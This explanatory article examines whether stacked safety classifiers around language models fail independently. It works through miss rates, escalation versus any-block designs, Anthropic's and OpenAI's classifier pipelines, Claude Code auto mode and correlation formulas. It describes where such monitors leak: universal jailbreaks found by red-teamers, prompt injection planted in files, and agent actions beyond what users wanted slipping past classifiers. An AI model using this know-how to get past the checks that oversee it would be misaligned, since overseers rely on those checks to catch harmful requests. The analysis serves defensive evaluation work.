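# Stacked content classifiers: whether they fail independently, and what a quoted residual attack rate means

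## What a quoted residual attack rate claims

A content classifier is a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. Companies that offer chatbots and other AI products run classifiers around the language model that writes the answers, to stop people from using the product for help with, say, building a weapon or breaking into a network. One classifier may check what the user types and another what the model writes back. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists the usual parts of a production system: a filter on the input, a guard model (a second language model that classifies prompts or replies), sometimes a probe (a small classifier that works on the protected model's internal activity instead of on the text), and sometimes a mechanism that interferes with the protected model's choice of words. Each of these parts is a layer, and the layers that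 together decide whether a request or reply goes through form a stack.

People who build or study stacks sometimes summarize one with a residual attack rate, the small percentage of attacks that still succeed with every layer running. They can get this number by attacking the complete stack and counting the successes, or by testing each layer separately and multiplying the error rates. Multiplying is quick and gives very small numbers, but it depends on several assumptions. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which method produced it.

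### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score for each text, which is higher the more the text resembles the prohibited examples from training. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags texts that score above it and passes those below. Some layers don't use a score. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a rule layer for AI agents (systems that act through software tools) in which a match with any of 174 text patterns decides the verdict.

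A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Harmful and harmless texts overlap in score. For example, a novelist's question about poisons may well score higher than a carefully worded attack. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. To improve both rates at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless texts overlap less.

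Alotaibi and Ahmed report figures for one probe on Vicuna-7B, a small downloadable language model. They drew their prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one about 93% of the time. They set the threshold so that the probe would block 1% of a separate set of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, it blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, a miss rate of 11%, but it also blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of harmless traffic, much as a miss rate depends on the kind of attack.

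The word "miss" needs a definition when a layer has more than two verdicts. The layers in Yang's stack can return allow, warn, block or review, where review passes the case to a human. One language model in the stack answered "review" on 47 of Yang's 560 actions that a layer should block. Those 47 cases add 8.4 percentage points to that layer's miss rate unless a human is available to catch them.

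### One thousand attacks

Suppose testers send 1,000 attacks to an AI product, first with every classifier switched off. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and it refuses 700 of the attacks. The other 300 obtain the harmful result. The share of attacks that do so, called the attack success rate, is 30%.

Now the testers switch on a single layer, A, and send the same attacks again. Layer A flags and blocks 900 and misses 100, so its miss rate is 10%. Those 100 reach the model, which refuses 60 and answers 40, so the attack success rate falls to 4%. This is the residual attack rate, meaning the attack success rate with the whole stack running, which here is only layer A. The model refused 70% of the attacks when it received all of them, but only 60% of those that got past layer A. The two shares can differ because the attacks that get past a classifier may not be typical.

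If the company replaces the model with one that refuses only 10 of those 100 attacks, the residual attack rate rises to 9%, though layer A has not changed. Real models also differ in how often they refuse. With no safeguard in place, an automated search by Alotaibi and Ahmed obtained harmful answers from Vicuna-7B for 74% of the behaviours they tested. The same search succeeded less often against Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger training to refuse. A residual attack rate always describes a stack together with the model behind it, so some writers count the model as a layer too. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a language model to a doughnut, a single layer with a hole in it, and warns that further training or sterner instructions do not add more layers.

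If we set aside the model's refusals for now and add a second layer, B, that also misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks when run alone, each layer has a marginal miss rate of 10%. The marginal miss rate is a layer's miss rate over all the attacks, regardless of the other layer. The testers can't calculate how many attacks get past both layers from the marginal rates alone. They have to check the 100 attacks that A missed and count how many B also misses. That count divided by 100 is B's conditional miss rate, and the same count divided by 1,000 is the joint miss rate.

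| How the misses overlap | Attacks that both layers miss | B's conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in common | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Half in common | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Exactly the same attacks | 100 | 100% | 10% |

B misses 10% of all attacks in every row. Two layers miss independently when B is as likely to miss an attack that A missed as one that A caught. In the second row, B misses 10 of the 100 attacks that A missed and 90 of the 900 that A caught, which is 10% of each group. In the last row, B catches none of the attacks that A missed.

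The joint miss rate always equals A's marginal miss rate times B's conditional miss rate, meaning its miss rate on attacks that A missed. The product estimate uses B's marginal rate instead, and is correct when B's two rates are equal. It is convenient because a developer can find marginal rates by testing each layer alone, or take them from the layers' separate publications, while finding a conditional rate requires running both layers on the same attacks.

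### The multiplication argument

According to the argument, three mediocre layers that each miss 10% of attacks together leave a residual of 0.1%. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third. By the same reasoning, every further layer of the same quality would divide the residual by ten again.

The argument draws on defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several protections against the same accident so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds related ideas in chemical plant safety ("layers of prevention analysis"), biosecurity (the "web of prevention") and nuclear weapons design, and describes the key as having several layers that are both independent and redundant. Most people now picture the principle as the Swiss cheese model, which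 came from the British psychologist James Reason. Each barrier against an accident is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that Reason meant two kinds of hole, errors by frontline workers and older faults such as a bad management decision or a flawed design. In the medical version that *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises, the holes open and close at random, and the patient is harmed when they all happen to line up.

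The picture suggests only that an accident needs several failures at once. If the holes move at random and independently, the chance that they line up is the product of the chances for each slice, and writers on AI safety have multiplied in this way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and disaster requires all of them to fail, its probability is one in ten billion. Dung and Mai mainly discuss methods of training AI systems, and they go on to ask whether such methods do fail independently, but the arithmetic is the same for classifiers. They also point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth when describing their approach to safety.

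The claim appears in several recent texts about stacks around a language model. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers around government chatbots, with the Swiss cheese model as its design philosophy. It gives the chance of an attack passing every layer as the "product of each layer's individual failure probability", although Patil later allows for some correlation and asks for measurements. Yang, who set out to test the argument, calculates that if the layers failed independently, a rule layer that misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a language model that misses 10.5% would together miss about 1.4%.

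Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, complain that everyone recommends layers and nobody calculates how much protection a layer adds. Their calculation uses invented rates and counts the protected model as a layer. The model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the shares they let through (0.4, 0.3 and 0.5) gives 6%, compared with 40% for the model alone. Because the calculation includes the model, the result is an attack success rate. A product over the classifiers alone estimates their joint miss rate, and anyone who quotes it as a residual attack rate is assuming that the model answers every attack that reaches it.

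### The premises

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the residual attack rate only if a flag from any one layer is enough to block a request. In such an any-block stack, the attacks that get through are exactly those that every layer missed. The product does not give the residual rate for an escalation stack, where a later layer examines only what an earlier one flagged and both must flag a request to block it. The any-block rule also raises false positives, because a harmless request must get past every layer. Darapaneni and colleagues put the false-positive rate in their example at 4.9% of legitimate requests. Patil estimates 7.8% for seven layers whose individual rates run from zero to 3.5%, and calls that unacceptable for a public service. *CivicShield* lowers the estimate to about 2.6% by having three of the layers only add to a running risk score, so a flag from one of those three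 is no longer enough to block.

All the miss rates must also come from the same kind of attack. In the example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the input classifier stops 70% of attacks that the user types in, but only 5% of those hidden in a document the system retrieves, because the classifier never sees the document. Multiplying one layer's miss rate for typed attacks by another's for hidden ones would not give the residual rate for either kind. Measured rates can vary widely too. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of dangerous actions across three collections combined, but 6.1% in one of them and 52.9% in another.

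Alotaibi and Ahmed call independence the "multiplicative assumption". It is a stronger assumption for three layers than for two, because the second must miss 10% of what the first missed, and the third must miss 10% of the few attacks that have already beaten both. People who recommend stacking do not always say that this assumption needs testing. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, advises developers to stack several guardrails because "the mistakes of different guardrails and defense techniques are likely to be uncorrelated". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advises considering "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", with vaccines, masks and hand-washing as the model. Much of this advice would still hold if the layers did not fail independently, since, as Alotaibi and Ahmed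 point out, a second layer lowers the residual whenever it blocks anything that the first let through. But the specific figure of 0.1%, rather than 1% or 5%, depends on independence.

The last premise is that the attacker does not adapt. Testers usually find a miss rate by running a layer on a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written beforehand and not changed in response to the defence. Reason's picture fits this well, because hospital hazards do not arise from someone searching for the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the model as drawing attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Yang says explicitly that the measurements in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* involve no adaptive attacker, and that they describe three collections of actions and not the worst case. The one attack in 1,000 is likewise a count over a fixed list, so it does not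 cover a person who gets a refusal, rewrites the request and tries again.

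## How a stack combines its classifiers' verdicts

Many production stacks are escalation stacks, which block a request only if more than one classifier flags it. Developers choose them to avoid running their best classifier on all traffic and to reduce false positives. If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, independently of each other, a stack that blocks when either one flags a request misses 0.25% of attacks, while a stack that requires both flags misses 9.75%.

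### One flag or two

Suppose a stack has two layers, A and B. If it is an any-block stack, its miss rate is simply the joint miss rate.

In an escalation stack, an attack that A doesn't flag goes straight to the model without B seeing it, and one that A flags still gets through if B then clears it. An attack therefore gets through if either layer misses it. Adding the two marginal miss rates, m1 and m2, counts the attacks that both layers miss twice, so we have to subtract them once:

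miss rate of an escalation stack = m1 + m2 − joint miss rate

Here m2 is B's miss rate on all attacks, including those that A would not escalate to B. The joint miss rate can't be larger than the smaller of m1 and m2, so an escalation stack misses at least as many attacks as its worse layer would miss alone.

If each layer misses 5% of attacks, the two designs compare as follows.

| How the misses overlap | Any-block stack misses | Escalation stack misses |
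|---|---|---|
| No attack in common | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Exactly the same attacks | 5% | 5% |

Overlapping misses hurt an any-block stack because B fails to catch the attacks that A has already missed. They help an escalation stack because an attack that both classifiers miss gets through only once, while separate misses would let two attacks through. If each layer independently misses 5% of attacks, an escalation stack misses 9.75%, which is 39 times the 0.25% given by multiplying the two rates.

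An any-block stack can catch more attacks than an escalation stack, but it can also block more harmless requests. If each of two layers independently flags 5% of harmless requests, an any-block stack blocks 9.75% of them and an escalation stack blocks 0.25%. If both layers flag the same harmless requests, each stack blocks 5%. A developer who chooses escalation gives up some detection to block fewer harmless requests or to save money.

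In practice the two stages rarely have equal error rates. The developer sets A's threshold low, so that A flags nearly every attack and a lot of harmless traffic, and relies on B to clear the harmless traffic. The stack's miss rate is then close to B's but can't be lower, because the stack never catches an attack that B would miss.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used both designs. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules, and guard mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read the reply, and an attack had to get past both. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt that version, attacked it further, and compared it with three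 newer systems.

The output classifier in the 2025 design judged a reply without seeing the prompt, so it could miss harmful replies that look harmless out of context. Anthropic's researchers then tried a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and checks the reply in context as the model writes it. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

An escalation stack of two exchange classifiers reduces the compute needed. The first classifier examines all traffic and is about a third of the size of the second, with about a third of the compute per run. Its threshold is set to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, and at that setting it sends about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. If one run of the larger classifier takes one unit of compute, 100 exchanges take about 33 units for the small classifier and about 10 for the large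 one. The first stage therefore uses about 77% of the total, which matches the paper's figure.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has already computed that activity. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged and refused 0.05%, or 50 in every 100,000.

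| System | How it reaches a verdict | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Either can block | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier decides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Both stages must flag | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
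| Final system | Probe escalates, then an averaged score decides | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues stress the fall in refusals from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original 2025 system. The improvement is much smaller when measured against their own rebuilt version of that system, which refused 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two-stage version did. The newer designs mainly reduced the compute needed to run the classifiers.

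### Why vulnerabilities per query are not a miss rate

The red-team columns in the table come from a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders, up to $35,000 in the later rounds, to find one attack strategy that would work on eight set questions about weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that got the model to answer more than five of the eight, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the 2025 design, or about 0.019 per thousand queries. The rate was about 0.009 per thousand for both the exchange classifier and the two-stage version.

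The rate of 0.009 per thousand divides a count of strategies by a count of messages, so it doesn't mean that the stack misses one attack in 110,000. A tester may send thousands of messages while developing one strategy, many of them failed drafts or small variations. The count of strategies also leaves out most of what a miss rate would include. If a message gets one dangerous answer but the same approach works on only three of the eight questions, the classifiers have missed an attack, yet the number of high-risk vulnerabilities stays at zero.

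In the same paper, one probe working alone had an attack success rate of roughly 1.4%, or 14 per thousand, on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges. The probe isn't one of the four systems in the table, so its rate doesn't estimate their miss rates. But a reader who took 0.009 per thousand as a miss rate would be comparing it with numbers of about that size, which are on a very different scale.

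The rate also depends on who the attackers are and the conditions of the test. Between the exchange classifier and the two-stage version, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the 2025 design to Claude Opus 4 in the next two systems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because earlier work found that such a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers. Even so, the rate is most useful as a rough comparison between systems tested under similar conditions.

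A universal jailbreak here means a single strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to that of a model without safeguards. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools, but these are not among the five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system.

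The exchange classifier and the two-stage version had nearly equal rates, even though a first stage can only add misses. Anthropic had also upgraded the second-stage classifier from one based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to one based on Haiku 4.5, and this improvement may have made up for whatever the first stage let through.

### Averaged scores

A developer can also combine the classifiers' scores before anything becomes a verdict. In Anthropic's final system, when the probe escalates an exchange, the deciding score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. (An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the text.)

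When a stack averages its classifiers' scores, a strong score from one can outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other. Suppose that any score above zero counts as a flag. If the probe gives an attack −1 and the external classifier gives it +3, the weighted average is 0.8 and the system blocks the attack, although a rule that required both flags would have let it through. If the probe gives +1 and the external classifier −3, the weighted average is −0.8 and the attack passes, although a rule that blocks on either flag would have stopped it.

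Averaging the scores makes the combined miss rate harder to calculate from the individual ones. The average always lies between the two scores, so if the developer uses the same threshold throughout, the averaged system misses every attack that both classifiers miss and catches every attack that both catch. Whether it catches the rest depends on how strongly each classifier scores the attacks that the other one misses, which can't be worked out from their miss rates. In the example with 5% each and independent misses, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. Thresholds in real systems usually differ between the classifiers and the average, so this range is only a guide.

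On Anthropic's recorded attacks, averaging the scores of the probe and an external classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. It also let through fewer than averaging the scores of two external classifiers, which scored attacks more alike. But the system averages scores only after escalation. If an attack never pushes the probe's score above the escalation threshold, the external classifier doesn't examine it, so the whole system misses at least the attacks that the probe misses at that threshold.

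### Two thresholds

An escalation stack accepts its first layer's verdict when that layer finds nothing, but checks the verdict when it flags something. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) treats the two cases alike. The paper studies prompts asking Google's Gemini models for help with cyber attacks, and gives the probe two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack. A second language model decides only the cases in between.

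Such a cascade misses every attack below the lower threshold, plus those in the middle band that the language model misses. Of 1,000 attacks, for example, 20 might score below the lower threshold, 100 in the band and 880 above the upper one. If the language model misses 30 of the 100, the cascade misses 50 in all, or 5%. This result depends on the language model's miss rate on the attacks the probe was unsure about, not its miss rate on all 1,000, and those attacks may well be harder than average.

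Both simpler designs are special cases of this one. If the developer raises the upper threshold until nothing exceeds it, the probe can no longer block by itself, and the result is an escalation stack. If the developer instead lowers the lower threshold until nothing falls below it, the language model examines everything the probe hasn't blocked. Either one can then block, which makes this an any-block stack.

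A cascade that passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The error is a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed attacks. The paper's introduction claims that the cascade has a lower miss rate than Flash, but the graph it cites plots the weighted error. The error bars are also wide, and most overlap.

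There is still good reason to expect a mixture to help, because the probe and Flash each did better on a different kind of attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another language model had rewritten, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. In their tests, the error also rose again once the cascade handed too many cases to the language model.

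### Working from the stages to the whole

When a developer publishes an error rate for each stage of an escalation stack, the formula gives a range for the stack's overall miss rate, from the higher of the two stages' miss rates to their sum. OpenAI published such rates in July 2025, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software.

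A fast classifier first decides whether text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether the text falls into a prohibited category. OpenAI reports that the topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related text and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test, so they missed 4.0% and 16.2%. If both rates held for the same set of attacks, the pair would miss between 16.2% and 20.2% of them, or 19.6% if the misses were independent. Multiplying the two miss rates, as one would for a stack in which either classifier can block text on its own, would give 0.6%.

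The condition in that sentence almost certainly fails. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on text resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels for which text was about biology. An attacker who disguises the subject could make it miss far more than 4%. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, so 16.2% probably overstates its misses on more typical dangerous requests. The range of 16.2% to 20.2% illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for the product.

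ChatGPT agent also runs the pair on the user's messages, on calls to outside tools and on the final answer. If a block at any of these points is enough to stop the harmful result, the product is an any-block stack made of escalation stacks, and an attack missed at one point may fail at another. At any one point, an attacker has to beat only one of the two tiers, because text that the topic classifier mistakes for non-biology never reaches the reasoning model. The system card says that an attacker would have to bypass the model's own refusals and "all layers of system protection", which is true of the model and the monitoring taken together but not of the two tiers at a single point.

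Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a cleaner case because Anthropic measured the classifier's first stage and the whole pipeline on the same actions. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, but in auto mode a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. The pipeline blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

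| Test set | First stage alone | Whole pipeline | Second stage alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% | 10.4% to 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 3.9% to 5.7% |
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | at least 0.4% |

Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for the second stage, but it can be narrowed down. Of the 1,000 synthetic attempts, the first stage missed 18 and the whole pipeline missed 57, so the second stage must have cleared 39 of the 982 that reached it, a conditional miss rate of 4.0%. If it had examined all 1,000, it would have missed those 39 and from none to all of the other 18, a rate of 3.9% to 5.7%.

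Most of the pipeline's misses on both test sets come from the second stage, which Anthropic added to reduce false positives. The first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary employee actions, while the full pipeline blocked only about 40. If either stage could block by itself, the pipeline would miss at most 1.8% of the synthetic attempts, but it would also block at least 8.5% of those employee actions.

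These rates cover only actions that reach the classifier. Claude Code allows most actions under fixed rules without sending them to the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. A dangerous action that fits one of those rules passes regardless of the classifier's miss rate.

### A person and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported newer miss rates for the whole pipeline. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the pipeline with synthetic examples. The pipeline missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterward. The announcement doesn't break these rates down by stage, so we can't tell from them which stage improved.

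The same announcement describes an experiment that lets us calculate a joint miss rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands. Auto mode blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused. We get the rest of the table by subtraction.

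| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode is meant to replace the person, but the counts also show how the two would perform as a stack. If either could block a command, 110 commands (10.4%) would get through, hardly better than the 11.0% that auto mode missed alone. If a command were blocked only when auto mode flagged it and the person then confirmed the block, 916 (87%) would get through. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of 9.5% for the first arrangement, which is slightly too low because testers approved 95% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 86% of all commands.

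The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. They also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the time early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person's miss rate in such a stack therefore depends on how many requests they have already approved.

### Layers that change the text

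Some layers change what the model reads, while other layers do the blocking. Claude Code has one that guards against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. A probe checks this material first. If it looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning, and the agent receives the material along with the warning.

To calculate how many attacks get through, we need this probe's miss rate and the attack success rates with and without a warning, because the agent may ignore a warning or may resist an attack without one. Suppose the probe adds a warning to 900 of 1,000 attacks. If 5% of those 900 succeed and 30% of the other 100 do, then 45 plus 30 attacks succeed, which is an attack success rate of 7.5%. A better warning could lower that rate even if the probe detected the same attacks.

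Layers that rewrite a user's prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, need the same calculation. They also affect every later layer. A classifier may miss different attacks in the rewritten prompt than in the original, so the developer has to measure its miss rate again on the rewritten text. In Claude Code, the classifier that approves actions reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the outside material or the warning, so the warning can affect its verdict only by changing what the agent tries to do.

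Anthropic argues that getting past both the probe and the classifier is much harder than getting past one of them, but doesn't report separate rates for the probe. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, later tested the parts together by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the test provides very little evidence about how much protection the layers add.

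## Calculating the joint miss rate

For an any-block stack of two layers, a tester can calculate the joint miss rate from each layer's marginal miss rate and one measure of how much their misses overlap. The usual measure is the miss correlation, φ (phi). It is 0 when the layers miss independently, positive when they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

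### The formula for two layers

To calculate the joint miss rate, an evaluator runs both layers on the same list of attacks and records, for each layer, a 1 for every attack it misses and a 0 for every attack it catches. The average of layer A's entries is its marginal miss rate, m1, and the average of layer B's is m2. The product of the two entries for an attack is 1 only if both layers missed it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate.

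The covariance of the two columns is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product estimate:

covariance = joint miss rate − m1·m2

A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of both columns. For a column of ones and zeros with average m, the standard deviation is √(m(1−m)). Writing the covariance as φ times the two standard deviations gives

joint miss rate = m1·m2 + φ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

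Alotaibi and Ahmed use this formula for pairs of layers. It holds exactly for any list of attacks, whatever the reason the layers miss them. When φ is 0, the second term disappears, leaving the product estimate.

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the product estimate is 1% and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times φ. If φ is 0.43, the joint miss rate is 4.9%, almost five times the product estimate. Real layers can be this strongly correlated. Two of the language models that Yang tested each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions, and 29 actions got past both. Their joint miss rate was 5.2%, and φ was 0.43.

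Like a conditional miss rate, φ requires running both layers on the same attacks, so a developer can't calculate it from a test in which an attacker wrote a separate prompt to beat each layer. Suppose one prompt for a poison recipe gets past A and a differently worded one gets past B. A table arranged by topic would show that both layers failed on poison, although B might have stopped the first prompt and A the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge making this mistake in an earlier version of their work, which described layers as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different.

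### The limits on the joint rate

Even without φ, the marginal miss rates m1 and m2 limit the joint miss rate. It can't be higher than the smaller of the two, because the better layer misses every attack that both layers miss. It can't be lower than m1 + m2 − 1, or lower than zero if that sum is negative.

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of 1%, so the true rate could be as much as ten times the estimate but at most one percentage point below it.

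The lower limit matters when both layers are weak. Yang ran a rule layer and three language models on 558 pieces of risky code from another team's test set. The rule layer missed 431 and one of the models missed 407. Those counts add up to 838, which is 280 more than the number of pieces tested, so at least 280 pieces, half the set, must have got past both.

The marginal rates also limit φ. A correlation of 1 would require identical columns, and two layers with different miss rates can't have identical columns. If A misses 5% of attacks and B misses 20%, the most they can overlap is for B to miss everything that A misses. The joint miss rate is then 5%, but φ is only 0.46. The highest possible value, taking m1 as the smaller rate, is

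maximum φ = √(m1(1−m2) / (m2(1−m1)))

The same φ can therefore describe very different amounts of overlap. If A misses 5% and B misses 20%, a φ of 0.46 means B catches nothing A missed. If both miss 10%, it means B catches about half of what A missed.

In Yang's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions, a Claude Haiku model missed 59, and 6 got past both. Haiku therefore missed three-quarters of the actions that GPT-5.5 missed, even though the correlation (φ) between their misses is only 0.25. With these two miss rates, φ cannot exceed 0.35, so Yang also reports φ as a fraction of its maximum, which is about 0.72 for this pair.

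### When the product estimate is too high

Multiplying the miss rates can also make a stack look much worse than it is. Suppose A misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and B misses 500, but B misses only 2 of the 100 that got past A. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 5%, but the actual rate is 0.2%.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| A catches | 498 | 402 | 900 |
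| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate is 0.2%. Multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates, 10% and 50%, gives an estimate of 5%, which is 25 times too high. φ is −0.32, close to the lowest value these miss rates allow, −0.33.

Adding B cuts the stack's misses from 100 to 2, although a developer who looked only at B's marginal miss rate would probably reject it. B's poor performance on the other 900 attacks doesn't matter, because A already catches them. A developer might get a layer like B by training it specifically on attacks that A misses.

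Medical tests can complement each other in the same way. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for the virus that causes COVID-19 and a test for antibodies against it. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative because the infection may have cleared. Each test can therefore detect cases that the other is likely to miss.

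### Three or more layers

For a longer stack, multiply the first layer's marginal miss rate by the conditional miss rate of each later layer, measured on the attacks that all the earlier layers missed:

joint miss rate = m1 × (B's miss rate on what A missed) × (C's miss rate on what A and B both missed) × …

This chain rule always gives the right answer. The product estimate replaces every conditional rate with a marginal one, so its errors can build up from layer to layer. Yang's published counts for five layers allow a comparison of the two methods. Here, sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a catch.

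| Layer added | Missed when run alone | Missed among actions that got past every earlier layer | Actions still getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 59 of 560 (10.5%) | | 59 |
| Claude Opus | 59 of 560 (10.5%) | 29 of 59 (49%) | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet | 95 of 560 (17.0%) | 26 of 29 (90%) | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 560 (1.4%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 5 |
| Rule layer | 75 of 560 (13.4%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 |

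Multiplying the five marginal rates predicts that about one dangerous action in 280,000 gets past all five layers. In the test, one in 280 did. The last two conditional rates are based on very few actions and could easily differ in another sample, but the first three layers alone let through 26 actions, when multiplying their rates predicts about one.

The order of the layers changes the conditional rates but not the final count, as long as no layer alters the text. If Sonnet runs first, it misses 95 actions. Haiku misses 43 of those, and Opus misses 26 of the 43, the same 26 as before.

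Measuring φ for each pair of layers is enough to calculate the joint miss rate for two layers but not for three, even when every pair is independent. Suppose A and B each miss half of 1,000 attacks, independently of each other. The attacks then fall into four groups of 250. Layer C could follow either of two patterns.

| Group of 250 attacks | C misses when A and B agree | C misses when A and B disagree |
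|---|---|---|
| Both A and B miss | C misses | C catches |
| Only A misses | C catches | C misses |
| Only B misses | C catches | C misses |
| Neither misses | C misses | C catches |

In both patterns, C misses 500 attacks and any two of the three layers miss exactly 250 together, as independence predicts, so φ is 0 for every pair. The product estimate is that 125 attacks get past all three layers, but 250 do in the first pattern and none do in the second.

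Real classifiers won't follow such a neat rule, but the same problem can occur at miss rates other than 50%. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and every pair is independent, the share of attacks that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed report pairwise correlations and also calculate statistics over all seven of their layers at once, because pairwise results alone can hide how the whole set behaves.

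### Attacks that the model would have refused

Some tests report the attack success rate with one layer running instead of the layer's miss rate. The protected model's own refusals already lower this success rate. Multiplying the success rates for several layers therefore counts the refusals once per layer, although the model can refuse each attack only once.

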